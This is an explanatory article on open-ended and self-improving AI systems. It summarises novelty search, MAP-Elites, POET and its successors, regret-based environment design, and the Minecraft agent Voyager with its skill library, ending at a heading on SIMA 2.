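# Open-ended self-improvement in AI: from POET and Voyager to agents that rewrite their own code

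## Open-ended search and self-improvement: the ideas needed

Open-ended self-improvement in artificial intelligence is the attempt to build systems that keep improving with no fixed end goal and little human design along the way. Such a system may invent its own training tasks, store skills that have worked, or rewrite the code of the programs that carry out the tasks. It keeps useful results and builds on them.

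Open-ended self-improvement draws on two older lines of thought. One comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers try to reproduce in software the unending novelty of biological evolution. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on evolving optimisation algorithms, traces the idea of open-endedness to that field. The other comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1966 that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Systems built since 2019 range from POET, which invents obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that cross them, to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. They differ in which parts can be improved and in what they use to evaluate the results.

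### Why a search that keeps the best scorer gets stuck

Most search algorithms repeatedly make a small change to a copy of a candidate solution, score the copy, and keep it if the score went up. This works as long as a path of steadily rising scores leads to the goal, but often no such path exists. The search then gets stuck at a local optimum, a solution that any small change would make worse, although much better solutions exist elsewhere. Researchers call a score deceptive if following it leads away from the goal. In a woven finger trap, for example, pulling the fingers apart seems like progress but tightens the trap, and the way out begins with pushing them together.

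*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) shows how bad this can get using a simulated robot that has a fixed time to reach a goal in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot using six rangefinders, which measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and four radar sensors, which give the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the network by copying and randomly altering the better candidates over many generations. The natural way to score a robot is by how close it is to the goal when time runs out. But the harder of the two mazes has dead ends close to the goal, and the real route passes through places that score much lower. Robots that enter the dead ends therefore have the most offspring, while those that start along the real route die out. The algorithm solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, about as often as when random numbers replaced the score (4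 of 40).

Lehman and Stanley then kept the algorithm and all its settings and changed only the reward. In their method, novelty search, a robot scores well if it ends up somewhere that earlier robots did not. The novelty of a robot x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k nearest neighbours μᵢ.

Here dist compares the final positions of two robots, and the neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were novel enough when they appeared. Once a few robots have ended in a dead end, another that ends there gets a low novelty score. A robot that stops a short way along an untried corridor gets a high one, even if it is further from the goal than the others. That robot is a stepping stone, a starting point from which later robots can get through the maze. Novelty search solved the hard maze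 in 39 of 40 runs.

This result depended on how novelty was measured and on the maze's walls. The researchers, not the algorithm, chose to compare robots by their final positions. When they compared robots only by distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places now counted as alike. When they removed two outer walls, a robot could keep reaching new positions by wandering off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and search using the ordinary score in 2 of 100, a difference that was not significant. Novelty is a useful guide only where the environment limits how easily a search can find something new.

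### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity algorithms bring performance back in without letting one winner take over. They look for the best solution of each kind. The best-known example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe with the design of robots. The user picks a measure of performance, say speed, and a few features of interest, say height and weight. The features form a grid, with one cell for tall light robots, another for short heavy ones, and so on. The algorithm then works as follows:

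1. It generates some random designs, measures them, and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the design stored there.
3. It measures the copy and finds the cell where the copy belongs, which may be a different cell from its parent's.
4. If that cell is empty, or holds a slower robot, the copy moves in. Otherwise the algorithm discards the copy.
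5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

A slow, heavy robot therefore survives as long as no faster robot of its own build turns up, and its descendants may later take over a cell on the other side of the grid. Mouret and Clune saw this happen on a task in which small neural networks had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". They traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen winners, and the lines of descent often passed through many regions of the map. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites also found better single networks than an evolutionary algorithm that aimed at performance alone. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because they called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo every experiment. The retina task is also deceptive, which favours a method that keeps variety.

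In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations, and propose a version that needs fewer. The number of evaluations matters more when each one involves running a coding agent through a set of programming problems than when it involves a few seconds of simulated walking.

### What makes a process open-ended

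A grid has a fixed number of cells, so a search that has filled them all well has nothing left to find. Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and useful things. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) tried to give this aim a testable definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, programs, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer watches the sequence and keeps a model that predicts future artifacts. The system is open-ended to that observer if the artifacts are both novel and learnable.

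Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts. The two conditions are then:

- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is some T′ beyond T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). If the observer stops learning at any point, something still harder to predict lies further ahead.
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Having seen more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

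Two imaginary television sets show what each condition rules out. The first shows random static. Once an observer has learned the statistics of static, later pictures are no more surprising than earlier ones, so the set fails on novelty. The second set occasionally switches to a channel with a new, arbitrary pattern. Each switch surprises the observer, but the old channels don't help predict the next one, so the set fails on learnability. Like the robots outside the broken maze, it keeps producing differences that don't build on one another.

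Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and the time span. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them both new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight finds nothing new in them. They count POET as open-ended for a human observer, but only until its walkers can cross every terrain that its settings can describe. For AdA, an agent that trains on a huge space of generated 3D games, they estimate that novelty levels off after roughly a month of training. A language model trained on a fixed body of text is not open-ended for any observer able to model that text, although they grant that retraining on new data, or a changing context, weakens this argument.

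The definition has no separate condition for value. It accounts for what is interesting only through the observer's choice of error measure, so a system could meet both conditions and produce nothing that anyone needs. The learnability condition is also very strict, since a single misleading artifact would violate it, and the paper suggests a looser version that allows occasional exceptions. Its larger claim, that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, is supported by argument rather than experiment.

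### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) set out a research programme to which several later systems belong. Jeff Clune, co-author of MAP-Elites and later of POET and Hyperagents, contrasts two routes to general AI. On the manual route, people discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. The alternative is to write an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much of this as possible by itself. It would have to design neural-network architectures, improve the learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which agents learn. Clune judged generating environments to be the least studied of these tasks and probably the hardest, and offered POET as a first step.

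Clune has two main reasons for backing this route. The first is that researchers in computer vision spent years designing by hand the features a program should look for, until learned features began to outperform them around 2012. He expects the same to happen in the rest of machine learning. The second is that the approach has worked once, because Darwinian evolution is a simple algorithm and it produced the human mind. The second reason is weaker because evolution used a whole planet and an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knows whether a process that used much less could keep the parts of evolution that mattered. Clune thought his route somewhat more likely to arrive first, but he was highly uncertain.

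Deception explains why Clune did not propose scoring agents on intelligence. An IQ test can't guide the breeding of intelligence from bacteria, because every bacterium would get the same score. Similarly, rewarding engineers for devices that heat food faster would not have led to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. Clune hoped that an expanding collection of challenges and solutions would supply the stepping stones. But this approach needs a score for deciding which new challenges to keep, and he admitted that he did not know what it should be.

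Foundation models, large pretrained models such as language models, later offered a partial answer. Hughes and colleagues argue that because these models are trained on so much human writing, they can propose sensible variations on an existing artifact and estimate which ones people would find interesting. This departs from Clune's idea of an algorithm that starts from scratch. In some systems, a model therefore helps evaluate the search as well as generate its ideas.

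### Weights, scaffold, task agent and meta agent

An agent built on a foundation model has two parts that can be changed separately. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent as a pair (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Σ is the scaffold, the code and text around the model: its prompts, memory, tools, and the control logic that determines what happens next. Changing the weights requires further training, which is slow and expensive and affects the model's behaviour everywhere, while changing the scaffold only requires editing a file, which is quick and easy to undo. A model is called frozen if its weights stay the same throughout a run.

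A small coding agent might consist of a frozen language model and two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that reads and edits files. A user gives it a program with a bug, the agent edits the program, and tests show whether the bug is gone. The agent might keep failing on long files because its editing tool can only replace a whole file at once. A second program could then read the record of these failures and edit the agent's source code to add a command that replaces only selected lines. The agent may now pass tests that it failed before, even though its language model is unchanged.

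*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the program that fixes the bug the task agent, and the program that rewrites agents the meta agent. The tests are the evaluator, the part of the system that measures how good a new version is. One program can be both task agent and meta agent. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) treats self-improvement as one more coding task, in which the agent edits its own code.

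### Four things that a system can improve

An open-ended system first needs a supply of new tasks, because an agent stops learning when it has nothing hard enough to practise on. POET alters its obstacle courses and keeps a new one only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. People wrote both the procedure that alters the courses and the separate one that trains the walkers.

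A system can also add to its stored skills. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves routines that have passed a check and reuses them later. Ren and colleagues distinguish skills that act on the world, such as a routine for collecting wood, from skills that act on the agent's own configuration, such as a routine for writing a new tool. A large library of wood-collecting routines makes the agent more capable but doesn't change how it acquires skills.

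Other systems improve a program separate from themselves. FunSearch evolves programs that express new mathematical results, and Eureka evolves reward functions used to train simulated robots to move. The output can be very good, but producing it does not make the system better at searching.

A system can also improve itself through self-modification, in which an agent edits the code that produces its own behaviour. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* makes its main distinction between systems such as Voyager and systems that rewrite the machinery by which they improve. Even in the second group, much stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how it maintains its archive or chooses which agents to modify, and in the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the researchers fix the foundation model, the way parents are chosen and the evaluation.

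In recursive self-improvement, an agent's edits to itself must make it better at producing further improvements, as well as raise its score on tasks. A higher task score alone cannot establish that the agent has become better at improving agents. The line-replacing command in the example might help the agent fix users' bugs without helping it the next time it rewrites itself. To test for this, an experimenter has to give the old and new versions the same agent to improve and compare the results.

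## POET: inventing obstacle courses and the walkers that solve them

Clune offered POET as a first step towards generated training environments. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) applied it to obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. POET keeps a population of courses, each paired with a neural network that controls the walker. It makes new courses by altering old ones, trains each network on its own course, and occasionally lets a network from one course replace the one on another.

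### The walker and its courses

The walker lives in a two-dimensional world and has a hull and two legs, with motors at the hips and knees. Its network receives 24 inputs: ten distance readings from rangefinders and 14 measurements of the walker's own body, such as its speed and whether its feet touch the ground. Four outputs drive the motors. At each time step the walker earns

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in hull angle) − 0.00035 × (torque applied).

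A walker that falls loses 100 points, and the attempt ends. Otherwise the attempt ends when the walker reaches the far end of the course or after 2,000 time steps. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved if the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230, which in their experience meant it walked reasonably efficiently.

Five parameters describe the terrain:

| Parameter | Value when it first appears | Change per mutation | Maximum |
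|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Gap width | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Step height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10.0 |

Each course specifies stump height, gap width and step height as ranges, so one course can mix low stumps with high ones. POET stores a random seed with each course so it can rebuild exactly the same terrain later. It can combine these obstacles in many ways, but it cannot invent a new kind.

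### The main loop

POET starts with flat ground and a network with random weights. In every iteration it trains each walker on its own course, using a method called evolution strategies. Let θ be the network's weights and E(θ) the score it gets. The program makes n = 512 copies of the network, adds random noise to the weights of each, and runs them all on the course. It then estimates which direction of change would raise the score:

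∇J(θ) ≈ (1/(nσ)) · Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, n.

Here J(θ) is the expected score of the noisy copies, εᵢ is the random noise in copy i, and σ sets the size of the noise. Noise that led to a high score counts for more in the sum, so the weights move in that direction. The method needs only scores from the simulator, and Wang and colleagues note that other reinforcement-learning algorithms could replace it.

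At longer intervals POET creates new courses. A course may have children once its walker scores 200, a little short of solving it. POET picks parents at random from the eligible courses, changes some or all of their parameters, and repeats this until it has 512 children. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's walker, and POET keeps the child only if that walker's score on it meets the minimal criterion:

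50 ≤ E_child(θ_child) ≤ 300.

A score under 50 suggests that the course is too hard for the walker to make progress, and a score over 300 suggests that the walker has little left to learn there. POET took the idea from minimal criterion coevolution, an algorithm by Brant and Stanley that evolved mazes together with programs to solve them. Their algorithm accepted a new maze only if an existing program could solve it. POET also accepts courses that no walker can solve yet, as long as a walker seems able to learn to solve them.

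Suppose POET makes three children from a course with low stumps. The first has wide gaps, and the copied walker scores only 40 on it, so POET discards the course as too hard. The second has slightly higher stumps, and the walker scores 180, so the course passes. The third has even lower stumps than the original, and the walker scores 310, so POET discards it as too easy. POET then tries all the current walkers on the second course, both as they are and after one training step there, and picks the best. If that walker scores 240, it joins the population with the course, but if it scores 310, POET drops the course as too easy.

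The order of these checks matters. A walker already trained on gaps might have scored 150 on the course with wide gaps, but POET discards the course before trying any other walker. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment* (Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette, 2021) describes its own version of POET, which first tries every walker on each new course and then applies the criterion to the best one.

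POET also limits how many children it admits at once, and Wang and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of how it chooses between them. In their description of the experiments, POET admits the children with the lowest scores first. In the pseudocode in their supplement, it ranks the children by novelty, goes down the list repeating the checks with other walkers, and stops when it reaches the limit. If a fourth child had scored 90 and there were room for only one, the first rule would prefer it to the child that scored 180, whereas the pseudocode would try the more novel of the two first. The pseudocode is probably the better guide, because Stensby and colleagues also put novelty first, as does *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), the team's follow-up.

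Like novelty search, POET measures novelty using the five nearest neighbours, but it compares the parameters of current and past courses instead of the places where robots end up. When the population is full, POET moves the oldest course to an archive but still uses it in later novelty comparisons.

The last part of the loop is transfer. At regular intervals, POET tries every walker on every other active course, again both unchanged and after one training step. If the best newcomer outscores the course's current walker, a copy of the newcomer replaces that walker. The courses and the walkers' weights change during a run, while the walker's body, the list of obstacles, the training method and the score thresholds stay as the researchers set them.

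### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues tested whether evolution strategies alone could solve the courses that POET had solved. They first ran POET with one kind of obstacle at a time and picked three solved courses, with wide gaps, rugged hills and high stumps. They then trained new walkers on each course from random weights, in five runs of up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while POET's walkers had all passed 230. The new walkers typically moved forward and then stopped in front of an obstacle. Standing still is a local optimum because a fall carries a 100-point penalty. On the course with gaps, one walker lowered a foot to the bottom of the first gap and balanced there until time ran out.

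This comparison favours POET in one respect, because all three courses were ones it had invented and solved. Direct training might solve equally hard courses that POET would never reach, but this kind of experiment could not find them. Wang and colleagues accept that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance.

The second comparison tested POET against a stronger baseline, which started on flat ground and raised the terrain parameters in small random steps towards those of the target course, moving to the next course whenever the walker scored 200. The target courses came from three POET runs that included gaps, stumps and roughness. Each run kept 20 active courses, lasted up to 25,200 iterations and took about 10 days on 256 processor cores.

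The researchers graded the target courses by three conditions: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4, a maximum gap width of at least 6.0, and a roughness of at least 4.5. These values are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times those in the standard "hardcore" version of the walking task. A course that met one condition counted as challenging, two as very challenging, and all three as extremely challenging. Agents trained with the gradual curriculum solved many of the challenging courses but fell well short of solving the very and extremely challenging ones.

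Each attempt had as many training steps as POET had used on the target course and the line of courses leading to it. That count leaves out much of what POET was running at the same time, so solving one particular course with POET would take more computation than the comparison suggests.

### Why transfer mattered

In one run, the walker on the original flat course learned to move forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET created a child course with small stumps and copied the kneeling walker to it. The copy kept stumbling, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET tried the upright walker on the flat course, where it beat the kneeling walker and replaced it. Given 3,000 iterations, the kneeling walker reached a score of 309 and the upright one 349.

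Wang and colleagues also trained the kneeling walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations with transfer switched off, and its gait did not change in any important way. In this case, training on a harder course led to a better solution for an easier one, which a curriculum that only moves from easy to hard would have missed.

To test how much transfer mattered overall, the researchers ran POET three more times without it. None of these runs solved an extremely challenging course, whereas POET with transfer solved many. The runs without transfer also covered significantly less of the space of possible courses. This is the best evidence in the original paper for keeping many courses going at once, because only transfer changed.

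It is less clear how often transfer helped. Each original run made about 19,000 attempts to replace a walker, and roughly half succeeded. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues suspected that many of these were false positives, since a newcomer could win by luck in a single noisy test. They then required a newcomer to beat the best of the current walker's last five scores both before and after a training step. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 50% to 22%, and POET still produced courses of the same difficulty and variety with about 80% of the computation.

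### Enhanced POET

Wang and colleagues introduced a measure called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, to find out when POET exhausts the terrain that its parameters can describe. A course adds one to the count if it is neither too hard nor too easy when judged against every walker produced so far in the run, and if POET eventually solves it. By this measure, the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations.

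Enhanced POET replaces the list of obstacles with a small neural network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. Mutations can change the network's weights and add nodes and connections, so early landscapes are flat or gently sloping, and later ones can become more intricate as the network grows.

Such landscapes have no fixed list of parameters to compare, so the old measure of novelty no longer works. The new one compares courses by how they rank the walkers. A walker that holds one leg high wastes energy on flat ground and may come last there, but it may come first among tall stumps. If a new course puts the walkers in an unusual order, it probably poses a new kind of challenge. POET computes the measure as follows:

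1. It runs every current and archived walker on the course.
2. It cuts off very low and very high scores, which reveal only that a walker has failed or has already mastered the course.
3. It replaces the scores with ranks and rescales these to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.
4. It measures the distance between two courses as the ordinary distance between their lists of ranks.

This procedure doesn't depend on stumps or gaps, so it could in principle work for any kind of environment. On the original terrain, though, it needed 82% more computation than the hand-made measure to reach the same results.

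Wang and colleagues ran the new system five times for 60,000 iterations. Each run had 40 active courses and took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The number of new courses solved rose almost in a straight line, slowing slightly after 30,000 iterations, which they attribute to harder courses needing more training. The comparison changed the terrain, the novelty measure and the transfer rule together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Direct training and a gradual curriculum again did significantly worse than POET on courses from the middle and end of the runs, even when PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, replaced evolution strategies.

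The researchers expect that this version would also run out of new courses, because a walker with a fixed body can cross only so many landscapes. The walkers were also specialists. When Wang and colleagues tried each walker on the first 80 courses of one run, none could solve most of them, and many failed on courses created before their own.

Stensby and colleagues let the walker's body change too. They kept POET's thresholds and its cycle of new courses and transfers, but replaced evolution strategies with a genetic algorithm that altered both the network and the size of the leg segments. When a body and its controller evolve together, the controller tends to become so specialised that any change to the body makes the walker perform worse, and the body soon stops changing. Populations evolved with POET kept a greater variety of bodies than those trained on flat ground alone or on a hand-made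 rotation of five courses. But the walkers from the rotation did better on many new courses, while POET's did well mainly on courses similar to those they had trained on.

### From a range of scores to regret

POET's range of 50 to 300 makes sense only for this walker and its scoring rule. To use POET on mazes, someone would have to find another range by hand. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues also objected that POET wastes computation by creating and testing many environments it then discards. They proposed choosing environments by regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score in the same environment.

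The best possible score is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it by training a second agent. The agent that the researchers want to train is the protagonist, P, and the second agent is the antagonist, A. With U for the reward that an agent collects, the estimated regret is

regret = U(A) − U(P).

A third program, the adversary, builds the environments. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for raising the regret, and the protagonist for lowering it. The adversary gains nothing from a maze with no way out, because both agents score zero, or from a maze that both solve equally well. It earns reward from mazes that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist cannot yet solve.

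The two criteria would treat the children in the earlier example differently. POET discards a course on which its walker scores 40, whatever other walkers could do there. The regret is 200 if the best possible score is 240, which makes the course worth keeping, but only 5 if the best possible score is 45. Regret can also measure room for improvement on an easy course. The kneeling walker scored 309 on flat ground, above POET's upper limit, but a better gait could earn 40 points more.

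In theory, using regret also guarantees that if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the protagonist's largest possible regret is as small as possible. In practice, training may never reach that point. Another problem is that a solvable maze looks worthless if the antagonist fails on it. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, add that the adversary is hard to train because it gets little feedback while it builds an environment.

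Their own method, ACCEL, has no adversary. It goes back to POET's way of making new environments by small changes to old ones, but uses regret to decide which to keep. ACCEL trains a single agent, the student, on environments from a stored collection. After each training round it alters the environment just used, tests the student on the result without training it, and stores the new environment if its estimated regret is high. To make this estimate without a second agent, ACCEL uses the student's own predictions of its future reward:

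(1/T) · Σₜ max(Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0), with k running from t to T.

Here T is the length of the attempt, δₖ is the error in the student's prediction at step k, and γ and λ reduce the weight of later errors. The sum is large when the student does better than it predicted, which ACCEL treats as a sign that there is more to learn.

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL on POET's walking task, but did not run POET itself because of the computation required. With gaps, stumps and roughness enabled, ACCEL produced a growing share of extremely challenging courses without any reward for novelty. On newly generated courses at that difficulty, its single walker succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% and 2% for two other methods of choosing training environments. It did badly on six settings taken from POET's published results, although 9 of 10 runs solved at least one of them at least once in 100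 attempts. This test was harder than POET's own, because each POET walker had trained on one fixed course, while ACCEL's faced a newly generated course every time. ACCEL also used far less simulated experience than POET, but the paper puts the amount at under 0.05% of POET's in one place and under 0.5% in another.

ACCEL trained a single agent instead of a population of walkers, so it dropped transfer, but making new environments from old ones still proved useful. In maze experiments, its agent solved 79% of test mazes on average, compared with 58% when random new mazes replaced the altered ones. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe a trade-off in which POET's specialists may master courses that a single generalist cannot, but may fail on other courses. They also found that descendants of a few environments could come to dominate a small collection, and suggested that larger problems might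 need something like Enhanced POET's novelty measure.

ACCEL uses regret instead of a hand-set range of scores, but it can still build only the environments its designers' parameters allow. Later systems loosen that restriction by having language models write environments as code.

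## Voyager: a Minecraft agent that builds a library of skills

The Minecraft agent Voyager sets its tasks in words, whereas POET varies terrain settings. Voyager stores what it learns as code that later programs can call. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to propose each task, write a program for it and check whether the program worked.

Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players gather materials and craft tools, and each level of tool lets them mine the material for the next. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron, and an iron one can mine diamonds. Players call this sequence the technology tree.

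### The three parts

The automatic curriculum uses GPT-4 to choose the next task. The prompt contains the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible, a description of the agent's situation, and lists of the tasks the agent has completed and failed. The description covers the agent's inventory, nearby blocks and creatures, health and position, with some details added only after the first 5 to 15 tasks. The next task must be new, interesting and not too hard. Wang and colleagues compare this to novelty search, but the curriculum doesn't measure how far a task is from earlier ones and instead relies on GPT-4 to judge what is interesting. OMNI-EPIC, a later system in which language models write environments as code, further develops this use of a language model to judge what is interesting.

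The skill library stores each skill as a JavaScript function. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a short description of the function. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, GPT-3.5 suggests an approach. Voyager combines this suggestion with the latest game feedback, computes an embedding of the combined text, and retrieves the five skills with the closest embeddings. In a test on 309 samples, the right skill was among the five 96.5% of the time.

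The prompting loop writes and corrects the programs:

1. GPT-4 receives the task, the retrieved skills and a set of basic commands, and writes a function.
2. Voyager runs the function in the game. It collects the game's messages, such as a note that the agent needs two more planks, and any errors from the JavaScript interpreter.
3. A separate call to GPT-4, the critic, receives the task and the agent's new state. It reports whether the task succeeded and, if not, suggests what to do.
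4. If the task succeeded, Voyager stores the function. Otherwise GPT-4 rewrites it using all this feedback. After four failed rounds Voyager moves on, though the curriculum may propose the task again later.

People wrote the basic commands, which include mining a block, crafting an item, attacking a creature and exploring until something comes into range. GPT-4 therefore doesn't have to read the screen or control individual key presses.

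### From a furnace to smelted iron

Suppose the agent has a stone pickaxe and a little cobblestone, and the curriculum proposes crafting a furnace. GPT-4's first program tries to craft one immediately and fails with a message that the agent needs more cobblestone. GPT-4 then adds a step to mine more. After the new program runs, the critic finds a furnace in the inventory, and Voyager stores the program as `craftFurnace`.

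The curriculum later proposes a harder task, smelting five pieces of raw iron, which requires a furnace. Wang and colleagues print the program GPT-4 wrote for it. The program checks the inventory for a furnace and calls `craftFurnace` if there isn't one. It then places the furnace in an empty space beside the agent and smelts the iron with coal. GPT-4 did not have to work out again how to make a furnace, and a later program for making iron tools can call the smelting program in the same way.

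Some stored skills are narrower than the researchers intended. They told GPT-4 to write generic functions that first check for the necessary items, but one published skill smelts exactly five pieces of iron without checking for iron or coal. Another catches exactly five fish.

### Comparison with other agents

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general methods for language-model agents. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds reflection on earlier mistakes, and AutoGPT breaks a large goal into smaller ones. None of the three was designed for Minecraft, so the researchers adapted them. They told each agent to explore and collect as many items as possible, and ran each method three times, with 160 prompting rounds per run.

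Voyager found an average of 63 different items per run, 3.3 times AutoGPT's average of about 19. Reflexion found five in every run and ReAct at most four. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents. ReAct and Reflexion never made a tool. The next table shows the average number of rounds each agent needed to reach each level of the technology tree, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

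| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | never |
| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |

Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT, stone tools 8.5 times as fast and iron tools 6.4 times as fast. These ratios are uncertain because AutoGPT's results varied widely between runs. In the paper's table, AutoGPT made iron tools in all three runs, but the paper's list of the items it collected includes a run with no tools. The list and the table may cover different lengths of time.

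Comparing the two Voyager rows is a better test of the library. The library made little difference for wooden and stone tools, but with it Voyager reached iron tools eight rounds sooner. Voyager made diamond tools once with the library and never without it, which is too little evidence to tell whether the library helped there.

The researchers then emptied each agent's inventory, put it in a new world, and gave it four tasks it had not attempted before. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with up to 50 rounds per attempt. GPT-4 broke the tasks into smaller goals for both Voyager and AutoGPT.

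| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | never |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |

ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT failed every attempt without the library. AutoGPT succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts once it had the library, so another agent could use the stored programs. But Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts even without the library. For Voyager, the library mostly saved time, cutting the number of rounds by a fifth to a half.

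The diamond results also show how much the choice of task matters. Voyager without its library never made a diamond tool in 160 rounds of choosing its own tasks, but it made a diamond pickaxe in two of three attempts when the researchers asked for one.

### What each part contributed

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of Voyager one at a time and counted the items it found. Replacing the curriculum with random choices from a list of 101 items cut the total by 93%, because many tasks are impossible until the agent has done others. Without the critic, Voyager spent four rounds on every task with no check on whether it had succeeded, and it found 73% fewer items. Without the library, it kept finding items at first but tended to level off later.

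Voyager also found more items than a version that followed a fixed list of ten tasks written by the researchers. But that list led to mining a diamond, so it was a weak baseline for a test of variety. Voyager with GPT-4 throughout found 5.7 times as many items as a version that used GPT-3.5 to write the programs and GPT-4 for the curriculum and the critic. Much of Voyager's success therefore came from GPT-4's ability to order tasks, write code and judge results, which it had before the first run.

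### How open-ended Voyager is

GPT-4's weights were frozen, so Voyager learned only by adding to its skill library and its lists of completed and failed tasks. The models already knew a great deal about Minecraft from their training. Wang and colleagues let GPT-3.5 consult a Minecraft wiki but considered this optional because the model already understood the game well. Their experiments therefore cannot separate what Voyager discovered from what GPT-4 already knew. A game released after the model's training would be a better test of what Voyager can discover.

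The critic also limited which tasks the agent could set itself. The version of GPT-4 available at the time could not process images, so the critic could not check whether a wall stood in the right place. The researchers therefore had the curriculum avoid building, placing, planting and trading, which ruled out much of what people do in Minecraft. Voyager built a house only when people gave it visual feedback or divided the job into steps. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up that adds images, describes the original curriculum as focused on collecting resources from wood up to diamond.

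Even within those limits, the critic could be wrong. It sometimes failed to recognise string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider. Its instructions also tell it to accept a full hunger bar as proof that the agent has eaten. An agent that started with a full bar could therefore pass an eating task without eating, and Voyager would then store a program that doesn't work. The curriculum also set impossible tasks, such as obtaining a copper sword, which did not exist in the game.

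Voyager may count as open-ended under Hughes and colleagues' test of novelty and learnability if the observer is a beginner watching a run of 160 rounds. An expert would recognise nearly everything it made, and new items would eventually run out. Wang and colleagues showed that an agent can explore a familiar game for a long time without human instructions, which is a weaker result than open-ended learning.

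### Is a growing library self-improvement?

Voyager arguably improves itself, because it changes part of itself and performs better as a result. Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as an update that an agent makes to its own weights or scaffold, and a skill library is part of the scaffold. Voyager acquires a skill by completing a task, so stored skills that help it complete tasks sooner also help it acquire new skills sooner.

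The argument against calling Voyager self-improving is that its procedure for acquiring skills never changes. Voyager cannot raise the limit of four rounds, change how it retrieves skills or correct the critic's instructions, even if its failures can be traced to one of these. In their history of the field, Ren and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a truly self-improving system must inspect and rewrite its own operating logic or learning algorithm. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* adds that a fixed improvement procedure limits what the search can find.

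Both descriptions are accurate, but the evidence supports only the weaker sense of self-improvement. The experiments compare Voyager with and without a library, but not with libraries of different sizes, so they cannot show whether the benefits keep growing as skills accumulate.

### SIMA 2: learning new skills in the weights

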